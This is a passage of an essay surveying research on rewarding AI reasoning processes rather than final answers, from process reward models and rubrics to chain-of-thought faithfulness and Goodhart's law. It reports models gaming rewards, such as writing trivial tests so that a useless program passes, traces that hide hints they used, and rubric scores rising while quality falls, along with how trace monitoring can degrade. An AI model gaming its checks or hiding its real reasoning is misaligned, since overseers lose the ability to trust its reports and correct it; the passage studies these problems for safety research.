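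They point out that we already trust some conclusions because of the reasoning behind them. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because its parts and the plan for unfolding them were well understood, not because they had watched similar telescopes succeed. But nobody can test the steps of a moral argument the way engineers can test a telescope's parts before launch.

Stuhlmüller and Byun admit that developers can nearly always improve a system's score on a given measure by training the whole system to raise that score, and that systems trained this way replaced more structured ones in computer vision and language processing. They hope a process-based system could include a component to protect it by rejecting any change that would leave another part without a clear role. Ivan Vendrov doubted this, asking why the people maintaining a system would include such a component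 when they would be under strong pressure to train for results.

Vendrov also doubted that process-based systems are easier to make safe. He thought that if he knew what result a developer had trained a model for, he could probably predict its failures better than those of an equally capable program with thousands of lines of human-written code. He thought people might do better to spend their limited time specifying the result more carefully. That is reasonable when there is a result to specify, but in ethics there isn't one.

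Another commenter on *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* worried that we don't have the right processes for models to follow. This is a bigger problem in moral philosophy, which has no agreed method, than in reviewing studies of iron supplements.

In 2023 Steven Byrnes raised a different problem in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”*. Suppose an AI system thinks for an hour before printing each step. Nobody sees that thinking, and the printed step may not reflect it, so a judge who grades the steps is grading a series of small outcomes rather than the process that produced them. Byrnes allows that Ought may have meant to limit the hidden thinking between steps, but he doubts that a system with tight limits could do much useful work.

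### Building a score for each step

Pan and colleagues give formulas for both kinds of reward. Let *x* be the problem and *y* the model's response. With an outcome reward, training maximises the expected value of *R*(*x*, *y*), a single number for the whole response. With step rewards, it maximises the expected value of *R*₁ + *R*₂ + … + *R*ₙ, where *n* is the number of steps and *R*ᵢ depends on the problem and the response through step *i*.

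Suppose a five-step solution goes wrong at the fourth step. Its outcome reward is 0, while its step rewards might be 1, 1, 1, 0 and 0, which mark the first three steps as correct. But adding up the step rewards also favors longer solutions, since ten trivial but correct steps get a higher total than five useful ones. Developers can avoid this by using the average or the lowest score instead of the sum.

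A process reward model supplies these numbers. To build one, developers collect solutions, get a label for each step, and train a model to predict the label from the problem and the solution so far.

At first, people labelled the reasoning steps. In *Solving Math Word Problems with Process- and Outcome-Based Feedback* (2022), Uesato and colleagues found that rewarding final answers to school-level problems produced about as many right answers as supervising the steps. To get correct steps as well, they needed step labels or a reward model that imitated them. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman and colleagues had people label the steps of solutions to harder competition problems. A reward model trained on these labels was better at picking out correct solutions than one trained only on final answers.

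Labelling steps by hand is slow, so *Math-Shepherd* (2024) automated it for problems with known answers. A model continues the solution several times from a given step, and the step's score depends on how often the continuations reach the known answer. If six out of eight do, the step can get a score of 0.75.

This score measures how useful a step is to the model that continues from it, not whether the step is valid. A correct first step in a hard problem gets 0 if that model never reaches the right answer from there. The schoolchild who crosses out both sixes in 16/64 would probably get full marks, because nearly every continuation from 1/4 ends at 1/4. Math-Shepherd's labels are outcome grades passed back to earlier steps. A reward model trained on them can score new steps without an answer key, but producing the labels requires answer keys.

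### Rewarding sound derivations as well as right answers

Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *PRIME*, had models answer 2,500 questions in science, engineering and mathematics. Human annotators found that 17% of the responses were lucky guesses, with a right answer but a flawed derivation. Training that rewards only final answers gives full reward to each of these responses.

Wang and colleagues then trained two models with a stricter reward. A response earned 1 if its final answer matched the known one and a judge model found the derivation sound, and 0 otherwise. For comparison, they trained the same two models on the final answer alone. Across seven tests, mostly of mathematics and science, the stricter reward raised the average score of the model with 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) from 37.12% to 41.70%. The model with 14 billion parameters improved from 43.15%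 to 47.07%.

These tests grade final answers, so the gains are evidence that rewarding sound derivations makes a model right more often. A reliabilist about intellectual virtue would want this kind of record, although it comes from the fields where such records are easiest to get. However, the larger model's score fell from 41.26% to 31.60% on SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions from many disciplines. The smaller model improved on the same questions, so the cause of the drop is unclear.

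The judge model caught only 46% of the lucky guesses in a set of difficult cases that experts had labelled. Its usual rate is probably higher, because Wang and colleagues had selected cases on which this same judge gave conflicting answers when asked several times. They also trained models with four other judges and found that the judges that were more accurate on these cases generally produced better models.

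Tan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *PAPO*, got a less encouraging result from a similar reward. In their training method, the model writes eight responses to each problem, and training favours those that score above the group's average. When the reward depends only on the final answer, eight right or eight wrong responses all score the same, so the model learns nothing from them. The share of such responses rose from about 40% to 69% during training. Multiplying the answer reward by a score for the reasoning barely improved the results.

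PAPO instead adds a separate comparison among the right answers. A judge model, which sees a reference solution, gives each right answer 0, 0.5 or 1 for its reasoning, and training favours those above the average for right answers. In each comparison, the signal is a response's difference from the average, divided by the standard deviation. For a group of four responses, this works out as follows:

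| Response | Final answer only | Answer × reasoning | PAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, reasoning scored 1 | 1 | 1.51 | 2 |
| Right, reasoning scored 0.5 | 1 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Wrong | −1 | −0.90 | −1 |
| Wrong | −1 | −0.90 | −1 |

Training on the final answer alone treats the two right responses the same. Multiplying the rewards separates the responses somewhat, and PAPO separates them more. On OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, a 7-billion-parameter model reached 51.3% with PAPO, against 46.3% with final-answer rewards and 46.7% with multiplied rewards. When Tan and colleagues replaced the judge's scores with random numbers, the model did worse than with final-answer rewards alone, so the judge's assessments mattered.

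The two teams used different training methods, judges and problems, so it is hard to say why multiplying the two scores helped in one experiment but hardly at all in the other.

PAPO also led the model to write out explicit checks of its work more often. On problems that both models solved, the PAPO model did this in 47.7% of responses, compared with 22.7% for the model trained on final answers. Because the comparison includes only problems that both models got right, it can't show that the checks caught mistakes.

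Tan and colleagues also tried rewarding the model on the judge's score alone, whether or not its answer was right. Accuracy on OlympiadBench rose to 44.0%, then later fell to 2.4% as the model's responses grew longer and the judge's scores climbed to the maximum.

### Grading whole proofs

A proof question usually states what to prove, so the grade depends entirely on the argument. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a model to grade such arguments without a reference solution. They collected 17,503 competition problems, had a model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a sample of the proofs. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a sound proof with minor errors or omissions got 0.5, and a proof with a fatal error got 0.

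The grading model, or verifier, had to list a proof's faults and then give it a score. If the mathematicians' score was *s* and the verifier's was *s*′, the verifier earned 1 − |*s*′ − *s*|. A verifier could therefore earn full reward by giving a bad proof the right score while inventing the faults. To prevent this, Shao and colleagues had mathematicians grade the verifier's criticisms too, and trained a second model to judge whether the faults were real and justified the score. When they included its grade in the verifier's reward, the average quality of the criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96. The second model also produced those figures, so they may be too high.

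The team then trained a model to write proofs and assess them honestly. Its reward was 0.76 times the verifier's score for the proof plus 0.24 times a score for the model's assessment. A model that writes a worthless proof earns 0.24 if it correctly explains what is wrong with the proof, and nothing if it claims the proof is perfect. A perfect proof with an accurate assessment earns 1. So the model always earns more by admitting a fault than by hiding it, provided that the verifier can find the fault.

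As the proofs got harder, the mathematicians took longer to label them. Shao and colleagues had the verifier examine each new proof many times and check the faults it reported. If it found real faults in enough of these examinations, the proof got the lowest score given in any of them. If it found none in any examination, the proof got a perfect score of 1. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely, and the team reports that its labels agreed well with experts' judgements. Still, if the verifier misses a subtle error every time, the flawed proof is labelled perfect, and the next verifier learns from that label to miss the error too.

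For each of the hardest problems, the model wrote 64 proofs, examined each one 64 times and revised the best for up to 16 rounds. Mathematicians then graded the results. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human scored 90. When it did not fully solve a problem, it could usually identify the real faults in its own proof.

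This is the best evidence so far that a model can learn to grade reasoning without an answer key. But the mathematicians' scores were a good starting point because mathematicians largely agree about what makes a proof valid. Cooper and colleagues' raters agree much less about philosophical critiques, and a verifier trained on their scores would reflect that disagreement.

### Where the known answers come in

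Nearly all of this evidence comes from problems with known answers or from proofs that experts can check. The developers needed those answers or experts to build the process scores or to test whether the scores helped.

| Method | Source of the process score | Main measure of success |
|---|---|---|
| Human step labels | People marking solutions to mathematics problems | Right final answers |
| Math-Shepherd | How often continuations reach the known answer | Right final answers |
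| PRIME, by Wang and colleagues | A judge model, counted only if the answer is right | Right final answers |
| PAPO, by Tan and colleagues | A judge model with a reference solution, counted only if the answer is right | Right final answers |
| DeepSeekMath-V2, by Shao and colleagues | Mathematicians' scores, then automatic labels | Mathematicians' scores |

PRIME and PAPO show that a process score can add something to an answer key, but not that it can replace one. On a moral question, nobody can calculate the first half of PRIME's reward or identify the correct answers for PAPO to compare. That leaves only the judge's opinion of the reasoning, and accuracy collapsed when Tan and colleagues rewarded that alone.

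A developer could instead train a judge on mathematics and use it on ethics, but would then rely on a track record from another field.

### Rubrics for open-ended tasks

For tasks with no exact answer, developers often write down what a good response should do and have a judge model score each response against the list. Suppose the question is whether a city should charge drivers to enter its centre. A rubric might look like this:

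| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Gives evidence for claims about traffic | 3 |
| Answers the strongest objection | 3 |
| Says who would pay | 2 |
| Separates predictions from value judgements | 2 |

A response that meets every criterion except the first gets 7 out of 10, or a reward of 0.7. The developer doesn't have to decide whether the charge is a good idea. The judge can score thousands of responses, and anyone can see what the rubric rewards and argue for different criteria or weights.

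A developer who rewards a model using a judge model's scores gives up independent evidence that the scores measure what they are meant to. In *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) survey ways to reward models without a person judging each response. They call judge models' scores "proxies for the intended objective" and warn that the less a reward depends on independent evidence, the more room there is for poor calibration, errors that judges share, and models that exploit the score.

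In mathematics, an answer key can expose these failures, as it did when Tan and colleagues rewarded only the judge's score. The traffic question has no answer key, so a developer using the rubric would see only the rising reward. The developer would need people to read the responses to find out whether the reasoning had improved, and readers can make the same mistakes as a rubric, as the intelligence raters did when they gave marks for headings.

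Rubrics also don't settle which criteria matter. Someone who thinks drivers have a right to use public roads may want a response to start from that right, while an economist may prefer to start from costs and benefits. If the rubric gives marks only for estimating costs and benefits, training will teach the model the economist's approach, even though the developer never took a position on whether to charge drivers.

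### Rewarding foresight instead of results

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA* (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), propose training AI systems on tasks with several steps by basing the reward for each action partly on a judge's estimate of how much it will help later. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the best action at step *i* is the one with the highest expected value of *r*ᵢ + γ*r*ᵢ₊₁ + γ²*r*ᵢ₊₂ + …, where each *r* is a reward and γ, a number from 0 to 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. An action can therefore earn credit for rewards that arrive much later. Under MONA, the best action is the one with the highest *r*ᵢ + *a*ᵢ, where *a*ᵢ is the judge's estimate, which the judge must make without seeing what the action leads to.

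In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. It earned a reward if its tests were correct and another if its program passed them. Suppose the task is to count the vowels in a word. The model could test only words with two vowels and then write a program that always prints 2. It would earn both rewards, even though the program is useless. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write tests that all had the same answer, because those tests made the second reward easier to earn.

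MONA broke this link by judging the tests when the model wrote them, without giving them credit for the program's later success. The model trained with MONA earned less measured reward but did much better on good tests that the researchers had held back. Farquhar and colleagues also showed that the cheating can return if the judge's approval depends on the outcome. Labels like Math-Shepherd's are therefore unsuitable for MONA, because they are based on the outcomes that each step leads to.

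Farquhar and colleagues suggest that approval could come from human ratings, a prediction market, a whole research project, or a judge model that looks for "epistemic or pragmatic virtues". None of these requires a known answer. For example, a judge could approve an analyst's decision to look for historical precedents before making a forecast for 2100, without waiting until then to check the forecast.

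But MONA protects only against schemes that need several steps. A model can still earn approval by taking a single step that looks better than it is or by persuading the judge that its action is wise. If the judge is wrong about which methods suit forecasts of 2100, the model will learn the wrong methods, and no later result will correct the error.

MONA also discards good ideas that the judge can't recognise. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, made a move against the champion Lee Sedol that top players took for a blunder and later considered brilliant. A judge relying on foresight would have marked it down. Farquhar and colleagues accept this loss in order to avoid harmful strategies that people can't understand. In early 2025 they advised developers not to use MONA on existing systems, because those systems could do only limited harm.

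Byrnes expects the drawbacks to be much greater. He was assessing Holden Karnofsky's earlier version of the idea, and he assumed that future AI systems would learn somewhat as a human brain does, so his conclusions may not apply to language models. He agrees that the method would stop training from reinforcing the gradual power-seeking it was meant to prevent. But he thinks the system would try only to make its next step look good to the judge, not to make the project succeed.

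Suppose such a system is designing an aeroplane and proposes asking a supplier how it hardens its bolts. To reward this proposal properly, the judge has to tell it apart from thousands of similar ones that would achieve nothing. Byrnes thinks the judge might have to redo much of the project to do that.

He also doubts that a judge could reward honest requests for information. The system might say it is unsure about a laser safety rule and propose buying the official standard for $225. If it already knows the rule, the purchase is pointless, but the proposal looks just as conscientious. The judge can work out whether a careful person would be unsure, but not whether the system is.

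## When the written reasoning did not produce the answer

Byrnes's problem with the laser standard applies to any grade based on process. The judge can assess only the reasoning that is shown, and the person or system may have reached the answer some other way.

### Having good reasons and using them

Suppose a juror in a burglary trial hears sound evidence of guilt. The defendant's fingerprints were on the safe, and the police found the stolen watches in his flat. The juror votes to convict, but only because he dislikes people of the defendant's nationality. He would have voted the same way without that evidence.

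Epistemologists say that this juror has propositional justification for believing the defendant guilty, because he has good reasons available. He lacks doxastic justification, which requires him to hold the belief because of those reasons. He can still cite the fingerprints and the watches to explain his vote, and his explanation may be as good as the fair juror's, so someone who grades only the explanations would give both jurors the same mark.

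Philosophers usually hold that a person believes something for a reason only if the reason causes the belief or keeps it in place. Keith Lehrer (1971) objected with the case of a lawyer who trusts tarot cards. The lawyer concludes from the cards that his client is innocent of a murder, and then finds a complicated but sound argument for the same conclusion. Without the cards, the argument wouldn't have convinced him, because the crime is so horrible. Lehrer thought the lawyer still knows that his client is innocent. Many philosophers think he doesn't, since he would have believed the cards just as firmly if they had been wrong.

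Relying on good evidence may not be enough either. John Turri (2010) imagined two jurors who both convict because of the same strong evidence. One understands why the evidence makes guilt likely, but the other relies on a tea-leaf reading to conclude that it does. A judge who reads the second juror's list of evidence won't learn about the tea leaves.

These terms may also not apply to language models. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc, 2025) argues that language models form no beliefs and only continue text in statistically likely ways. If so, a model can't have doxastic justification. But researchers can still test whether a model would have given the same answer without the reasoning it wrote, whatever they think about machine beliefs.

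### People who misreport their reasons

The prejudiced juror may know why he voted to convict, but people can also be sincerely wrong about their reasons. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, 1977) describes a study in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. They picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None mentioned position as a reason, and when asked, nearly all denied that it had affected their choice.

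Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their choices with a plausible theory of why anyone would make them. As evidence, they pointed out that outsiders who only read a description of an experiment tend to guess the same reasons that participants give. On this view, people often name the real reason, but only because it is also the obvious one.

Critics thought the test was unfair. Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller (1978) pointed out that the experimenters discovered such effects by comparing many people, which no single participant could do. Ben Newell and David Shanks (2014) suggested that the shoppers may have worked from left to right and preferred each new pair unless it seemed worse. If so, the shoppers were right to deny choosing a pair for its position. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon (1980) argued that people report their thoughts quite accurately if they think aloud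 while solving a problem, but less accurately if they are asked afterwards to explain why they did something.

A later experiment avoids some of these objections. Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005) showed people two photographs of faces, asked which was more attractive, and sometimes secretly swapped the photographs before asking them to explain their choice. People noticed at most about a quarter of the swaps. When they missed the swap, they explained a choice they hadn't made, and some praised features that only the rejected face had, such as earrings.

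A model writes its reasoning trace before its answer, so the trace is more like thinking aloud than like an explanation given afterwards. That is a reason to hope traces are more accurate than the shoppers' explanations, but a model could settle on an answer early and write the trace to fit it.

### Planting a hint

Faithfulness is the degree to which stated reasoning reflects what in fact produced the answer. Researchers can't easily read this off a model's internal calculations, so they often create a situation in which they know part of the cause:

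1. They ask a multiple-choice question and record the model's answer.
2. They ask it again with a hint that points to a different answer, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is C.
3. If the model switches to C, they check whether it acknowledges the hint in its trace.

Turpin and colleagues (2023) ran an early version of this test, summarised in *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024). They found that models wrote reasoning to support answers they had taken from superficial cues in the question. Those models had no special training in reasoning. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested two models that had been trained to reason, using six kinds of hint. Some of the hints involved misconduct, such as a message giving the model an answer described as coming from unauthorised access to a computer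 system.

| How often the model acknowledged a hint it had used | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|
| All six kinds of hint | 25% | 39% |
| Hints involving misconduct | 20% | 29% |

The traces that omitted the hints were longer on average, so the models weren't leaving them out to save space. Both models acknowledged hints less often on harder questions. Chen and colleagues then tried further reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. Acknowledgement became more common at first, but levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on a harder one.

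Later work suggests that these figures don't apply to all reasoning. Following a professor's opinion takes no work, so a model can do it without writing anything down. Von Arx, Deng and colleagues (2025), at the AI testing organisation METR, used hints too complicated to follow without working something out, and the traces nearly always showed that the model had used them. A trace is probably more informative when the model needs it to reach the answer.

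Researchers have also found unfaithful reasoning without planting hints. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Iván Arcuschin and colleagues asked models pairs of questions, such as whether one river is longer than another and whether the second is longer than the first. Models sometimes answered yes to both and argued plausibly for each answer. This happened in 13% of pairs for GPT-4o mini but only 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its thinking mode. The same Claude model acknowledged only a quarter of the hints in the earlier test, so a model's rate of faithfulness depends on the test.

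*Lie to Me* (2026) notes that a model can appear faithful and still be hard to monitor if it leaves important factors out of its trace. The hint test catches such an omission only when the experimenter planted the factor. On a moral question, nobody knows in advance which irrelevant details might sway a model. A tester could still change a detail that shouldn't matter, such as a person's nationality, and see whether the verdict changes. This requires no answer key, but a changed verdict shows only that the model is inconsistent, not how it reached either verdict.

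### Two measures of whether the trace matters

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, tested whether training on correct answers makes models rely on their traces. Their first metric, Causal Importance of Reasoning (CIR), measures how much the answer depends on the trace. They cut the trace off after each token, make the model answer immediately, and record the probability it assigns to the answer it gave after the full trace. CIR is the average distance between these probabilities and the probability with the full trace, measured by the Jensen–Shannon divergence.

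Suppose a model gives its final answer a probability of 0.9 after the full trace. If the probability is 0.9 at every earlier point too, CIR is 0, because the model had effectively decided before it started writing. If the probability stays at 0.1 for the first 80% of the trace and then jumps to 0.9, the divergence (with base-2 logarithms) is 0.53 over that 80% and 0 afterwards, so CIR is 0.8 × 0.53, or about 0.42.

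The second measure, Sufficiency of Reasoning (SR), shows whether someone else could get the answer from the trace. The researchers delete the answer from the trace and give the rest to another model, once with the original question and once without it. SR is 1 if the other model gives the same answer both times and 0 otherwise. The test is lenient, since a trace can pass with several steps missing.

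A trace can score high on one measure and low on the other. The prejudiced juror's explanation would have a high SR because anyone could infer the verdict from the fingerprints and the watches, but a low CIR because he had decided before he considered them.

Yu and colleagues trained small models, mostly one with 3 billion parameters, on 40 kinds of puzzle and rewarded only correct answers. The models became more accurate, but CIR fell on 19 of the tasks and SR on 17. By the end, 18 tasks had a CIR below 0.1. Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points.

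They then trained models on the same tasks to answer without a trace. On tasks where both measures had ended up low, these models did about as well as the ones that wrote traces, and slightly better on average. On tasks where at least one measure had stayed high, writing a trace raised accuracy by 18 points. So on many of these puzzles, the models had learned to solve the problem without the reasoning they wrote. In one task that involved flipping and cropping grids of numbers, the trace often turned into a vague plan even as the answers improved.

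Yu and colleagues found two remedies. The first was to show the model good reasoning before reinforcement learning. On eight of the worst tasks, 64 examples written by a stronger model raised the final CIR from about 0.05 to 0.4 and the final SR from under 0.1 to about 0.65, and accuracy improved too. The second remedy was to add CIR or SR to the reward for a correct answer. Raising one generally raised the other, and accuracy stayed about the same. A model could have raised its SR by copying the question into its trace, but a stricter version of SR that removed such copies also improved.

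Larger models may behave differently on harder problems, because they may be unable to reach the answer without the trace. The measures could still be useful for unverifiable questions, since neither requires a known correct answer. A developer could calculate them for an essay on free will, for example. But a high CIR shows only that the trace affected the answer, which a fallacious argument can also do.

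### Keeping graders away from the trace

If a developer tries to improve a model's reasoning by rewarding traces that look careful and honest, the model can learn to write traces that look better but reveal less about how it reached its answers.

OpenAI therefore tries not to grade traces. Its *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* explains that the company uses traces to detect misbehaviour and wants to preserve this ability for as long as possible. In September 2026 the company published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which gives initial guidelines for training the most capable models. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, one guideline is that automated graders should not be able to see a model's step-by-step reasoning. The guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not the later use of a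 model. They also recommend live monitoring for dangerous actions, so the rule about graders leaves room for a monitor to read the trace as long as its output doesn't affect the reward.

Developers have found the rule hard to follow. OpenAI discovered that graders had accidentally seen traces while it was training several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. It found no clear sign that the traces had become less useful, but couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research mostly agreed with this analysis in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. A second Redwood article, *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, describes similar accidents at Anthropic. In one, a technical error exposed about 8% of the traces to the reward function during the training of Claude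 Mythos, and nobody noticed for a long time.

This policy conflicts with Ought's proposal to supervise the process, at least when the process is the trace. In mathematics, a developer can avoid the conflict by rewarding only correct answers, but that isn't an option for questions whose answers can't be checked.

One way around the conflict is to ask the model for an argument as part of its final answer and grade only that. Shao and colleagues graded their model's finished proofs in much this way. The ungraded trace can then provide evidence of whether the argument led the model to its conclusion. I think this is the best compromise available, though the developer can't directly reward careful thinking in the trace. Training the model to write persuasive arguments could still change its traces, since the same model writes both.

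Training could also reward traces for being informative instead of for looking good. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, propose an extra training stage that rewards a trace for how much it reveals about the model's own output. It requires neither labelled examples nor feedback from a monitor. They tested it on three models whose traces had become less informative in different ways, and the traces became easier to monitor in all three.

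However, this doesn't measure how good the reasoning is. If the prejudiced juror wrote that he would convict because he disliked the defendant's nationality, his trace would be highly informative about his verdict. Someone would still have to judge that the reasoning was bad, and if that judgement affected the reward, the original problem would return.

Traces may also become less useful even if nobody grades them. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) found that better initial training helps OpenAI's models solve problems without a trace, and that reinforcement learning can increase the models' control over what they write in one. The researchers call these two abilities imperfect proxies for how hard a model is to monitor, but they expect monitoring through traces to become harder as models get more capable.

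### When the argument is enough

If we only want to know whether a written argument is good, we can assess it on its merits, whatever caused its author to write it. If a mathematician dreams a proof and every step follows, it would be a mistake to reject the proof because it came from a dream.

This reply works for proofs because everything that supports the conclusion is on the page. A reader who can follow the steps has reason to believe the theorem without trusting the author. The Aunt Dahlia critiques are similar, since readers can work out for themselves which one succeeds, even if a model wrote it by imitating something it had seen.

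The reply works less well when a judgement rests on evidence the author selected. Suppose there are 20 independent studies of whether a traffic charge reduces congestion. Each has a 60% chance of a favourable result if the charge works and 40% if it doesn't. Ten are favourable and ten are not, so together they don't change the probability that the charge works. An author who already supports the charge cites eight of the favourable ones and describes each accurately.

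A reader who starts at even odds and thinks these eight studies are the only ones will multiply the odds by 1.5 eight times and end up about 96% confident that the charge works. Suppose instead the reader knows that there are 20 studies and that the author would have cited eight favourable ones whenever at least eight existed. At least eight would be favourable about 98% of the time if the charge works and 58% of the time if it doesn't, so the reader should be only about 63% confident. The cited studies are the same in both cases, so the drop in confidence comes entirely from knowing how the author chose them.

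A faithful trace would help here, because it would show which studies the author found but left out. A record of the documents an AI system opened would be even better, since the system doesn't write that record itself. The judge could also ask a second researcher to look for opposing evidence.

Many moral and philosophical essays are partly like the proof and partly like the traffic report. The steps are on the page, but the overall case also depends on which examples and objections the author included. Judges who know the subject can often supply a missing objection, but others are in much the same position as the reader of the eight studies.

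Even a sound argument may be weak evidence that its author's next one will be sound. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) mentions a game-playing program that was rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the program learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin. Its runs looked perfect until someone moved the coin. Similarly, the prejudiced juror is right about the burglar, but we wouldn't want him at the next trial, where the evidence may be weaker.

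## What happens when the grade becomes the thing aimed at

Bad reasoning sometimes gets a good grade by luck. Once the grade brings a prize or a training reward, this also happens because people try to raise their grades and training pushes AI systems to do the same.

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down when policymakers rely on it to control the economy. "Goodhart's law" now means the broader idea that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The law covers two problems. One arises whenever a judge picks the highest scorers, even if everyone works honestly. The other, gaming, arises when people or AI systems produce whatever raises the score.

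### Picking winners with a noisy score

Suppose an essay's score is its true quality plus an independent error. Across essays, both follow a bell curve with an average of 0, and quality has a variance of 1 while the error has a variance of *s*². The expected quality of an essay is then its score divided by 1 + *s*². An essay that scores 3 has an expected quality of 1.5 if *s* = 1, but only 0.6 if *s* = 2.

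Suppose a committee gives a prize to the highest-scoring of 100 essays. If the committee could see true quality, the winner would be about 2.5 standard deviations above average. Scores are more spread out than quality, so the top score averages about 2.5 × √(1 + *s*²). Dividing this by 1 + *s*² gives the winner's expected quality.

| Size of error (*s*) | Average top score | Winner's expected quality |
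|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 5.6 | 1.1 |

With *s* = 2, four-fifths of the winning score is error, but the winner is still better than an average essay. A pool of 10,000 would raise the winner's expected quality from 1.1 to about 1.7. Averaging the scores of four raters, each with *s* = 2 and independent errors, would reduce *s* to 1 and raise the winner's expected quality in the original pool from 1.1 to 1.8.

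These figures depend on the bell curve. If very large errors are much more common than in a bell curve, the top score may be nearly all error, and the winner may be hardly better than average.

### Producing whatever the score rewards

Picking the top scorer favours essays that already benefit from scoring errors, and a writer who knows what causes those errors can make them larger. Suppose the judges, without noticing, add 0.1 to an essay's score for each source it cites. An honest writer cites 20 sources, while a writer who only wants the prize cites 80 and gains 6 points over the honest writer. That gain is more than the average top score in the last row of the table, and the writer could increase it by citing 150 sources.

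The essay may also get worse, because the time spent collecting sources could have gone into thinking. Dividing by 1 + *s*² no longer gives the expected quality, since that calculation assumes the error is independent of the essay's quality. If the weakest writers pad the most, a higher score can indicate lower quality.

Reinforcement learning can turn noisy selection into gaming without anyone intending to cheat. Training favours the responses that score best, including any that scored well because the judge made a mistake, so the model learns to cause the same mistake again.

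Most of the qualities that a process grade might reward have a cheap imitation:

| Quality | Cheap imitation | What the judge would have to check |
|---|---|---|
| Use of evidence | Citing more sources | Whether each source supports the claim |
| Humility | Hedging every sentence | Whether confidence rises and falls with the evidence |
| Fairness to opponents | Listing objections without weighing them | Whether the strongest objection gets an answer or changes the conclusion |
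| Effort | Writing more | Whether a shorter version would lose anything |

Constant hedging is especially hard to penalise on moral questions because nobody can score calibration on them. Human analysts may also hedge to protect themselves from reviewers.

Effort and motive are the easiest qualities to imitate. A judge can examine a step in an argument directly, but has to infer effort and motive from signs such as length or an earnest tone. A sign is good evidence only if people who lack the quality find it harder to produce. A forty-page report used to show that an analyst had worked for weeks, because it took that long to write, but a language model can write one in minutes. The signs of a good motive are weaker still, since anyone can write "I have tried to be fair to both sides" whether or not they tried.

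*OPD Before RL* (2026) describes judge models giving high rubric scores to responses that merely claimed to be correct or to meet the criteria. It tries to fix this by regrading those responses, telling the judge not to reward such claims and to quote the text that supports each score. At one point in training, the original grading also gave full marks to all eight responses on 41.2% of prompts, so the rubric score couldn't be used to rank them.

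### Scores that rise while the work gets worse

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this problem in 2022. They used one reward model in place of human raters and trained other reward models to imitate its ratings. When they optimised a language model's responses against an imitation, the imitation's score kept rising, but the original reward model's rating rose and then fell. Researchers call this reward over-optimisation.

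The same thing happens with rubrics. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical rubrics and tested it on a separate set of medical questions every 20 steps. The judge used in training gave steadily higher scores, reaching 72%. A stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined. In science, the stronger judge's score fell by about 22 points from its peak within 600 steps.

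In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) looked at where such gains come from. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions, each with its own rubric, and a judge model decided which criteria each response met. Every 25 training steps, three stronger models from different companies checked the criteria that the judge had newly marked as met. The researchers counted a mark as wrong only if all three rejected it.

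| Judge used in training | Wrong marks, medical | Wrong marks, science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weaker) | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (stronger) | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With the weaker judge, a growing share of what the model learned was how to get credit without meeting the criteria. In about a third of the wrong marks, the criterion had several parts and the response met only some of them.

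A stronger judge made fewer mistakes, but the rubric was still a poor description of quality. After medical training with the stronger judge, the three outside models preferred the trained model's responses on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's on 78.4% when they didn't. On scales from 1 to 7, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

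The content of the rubrics may explain why. Criteria that ask for something to appear, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, carried 90.2% of the weight, while criteria that require true claims or forbid unwanted material carried 8.6%. People can easily list what a good answer should contain, but they can't list every way it might mislead. Mahmoud and colleagues consider this imbalance a plausible explanation, though they didn't test it by changing the weights.

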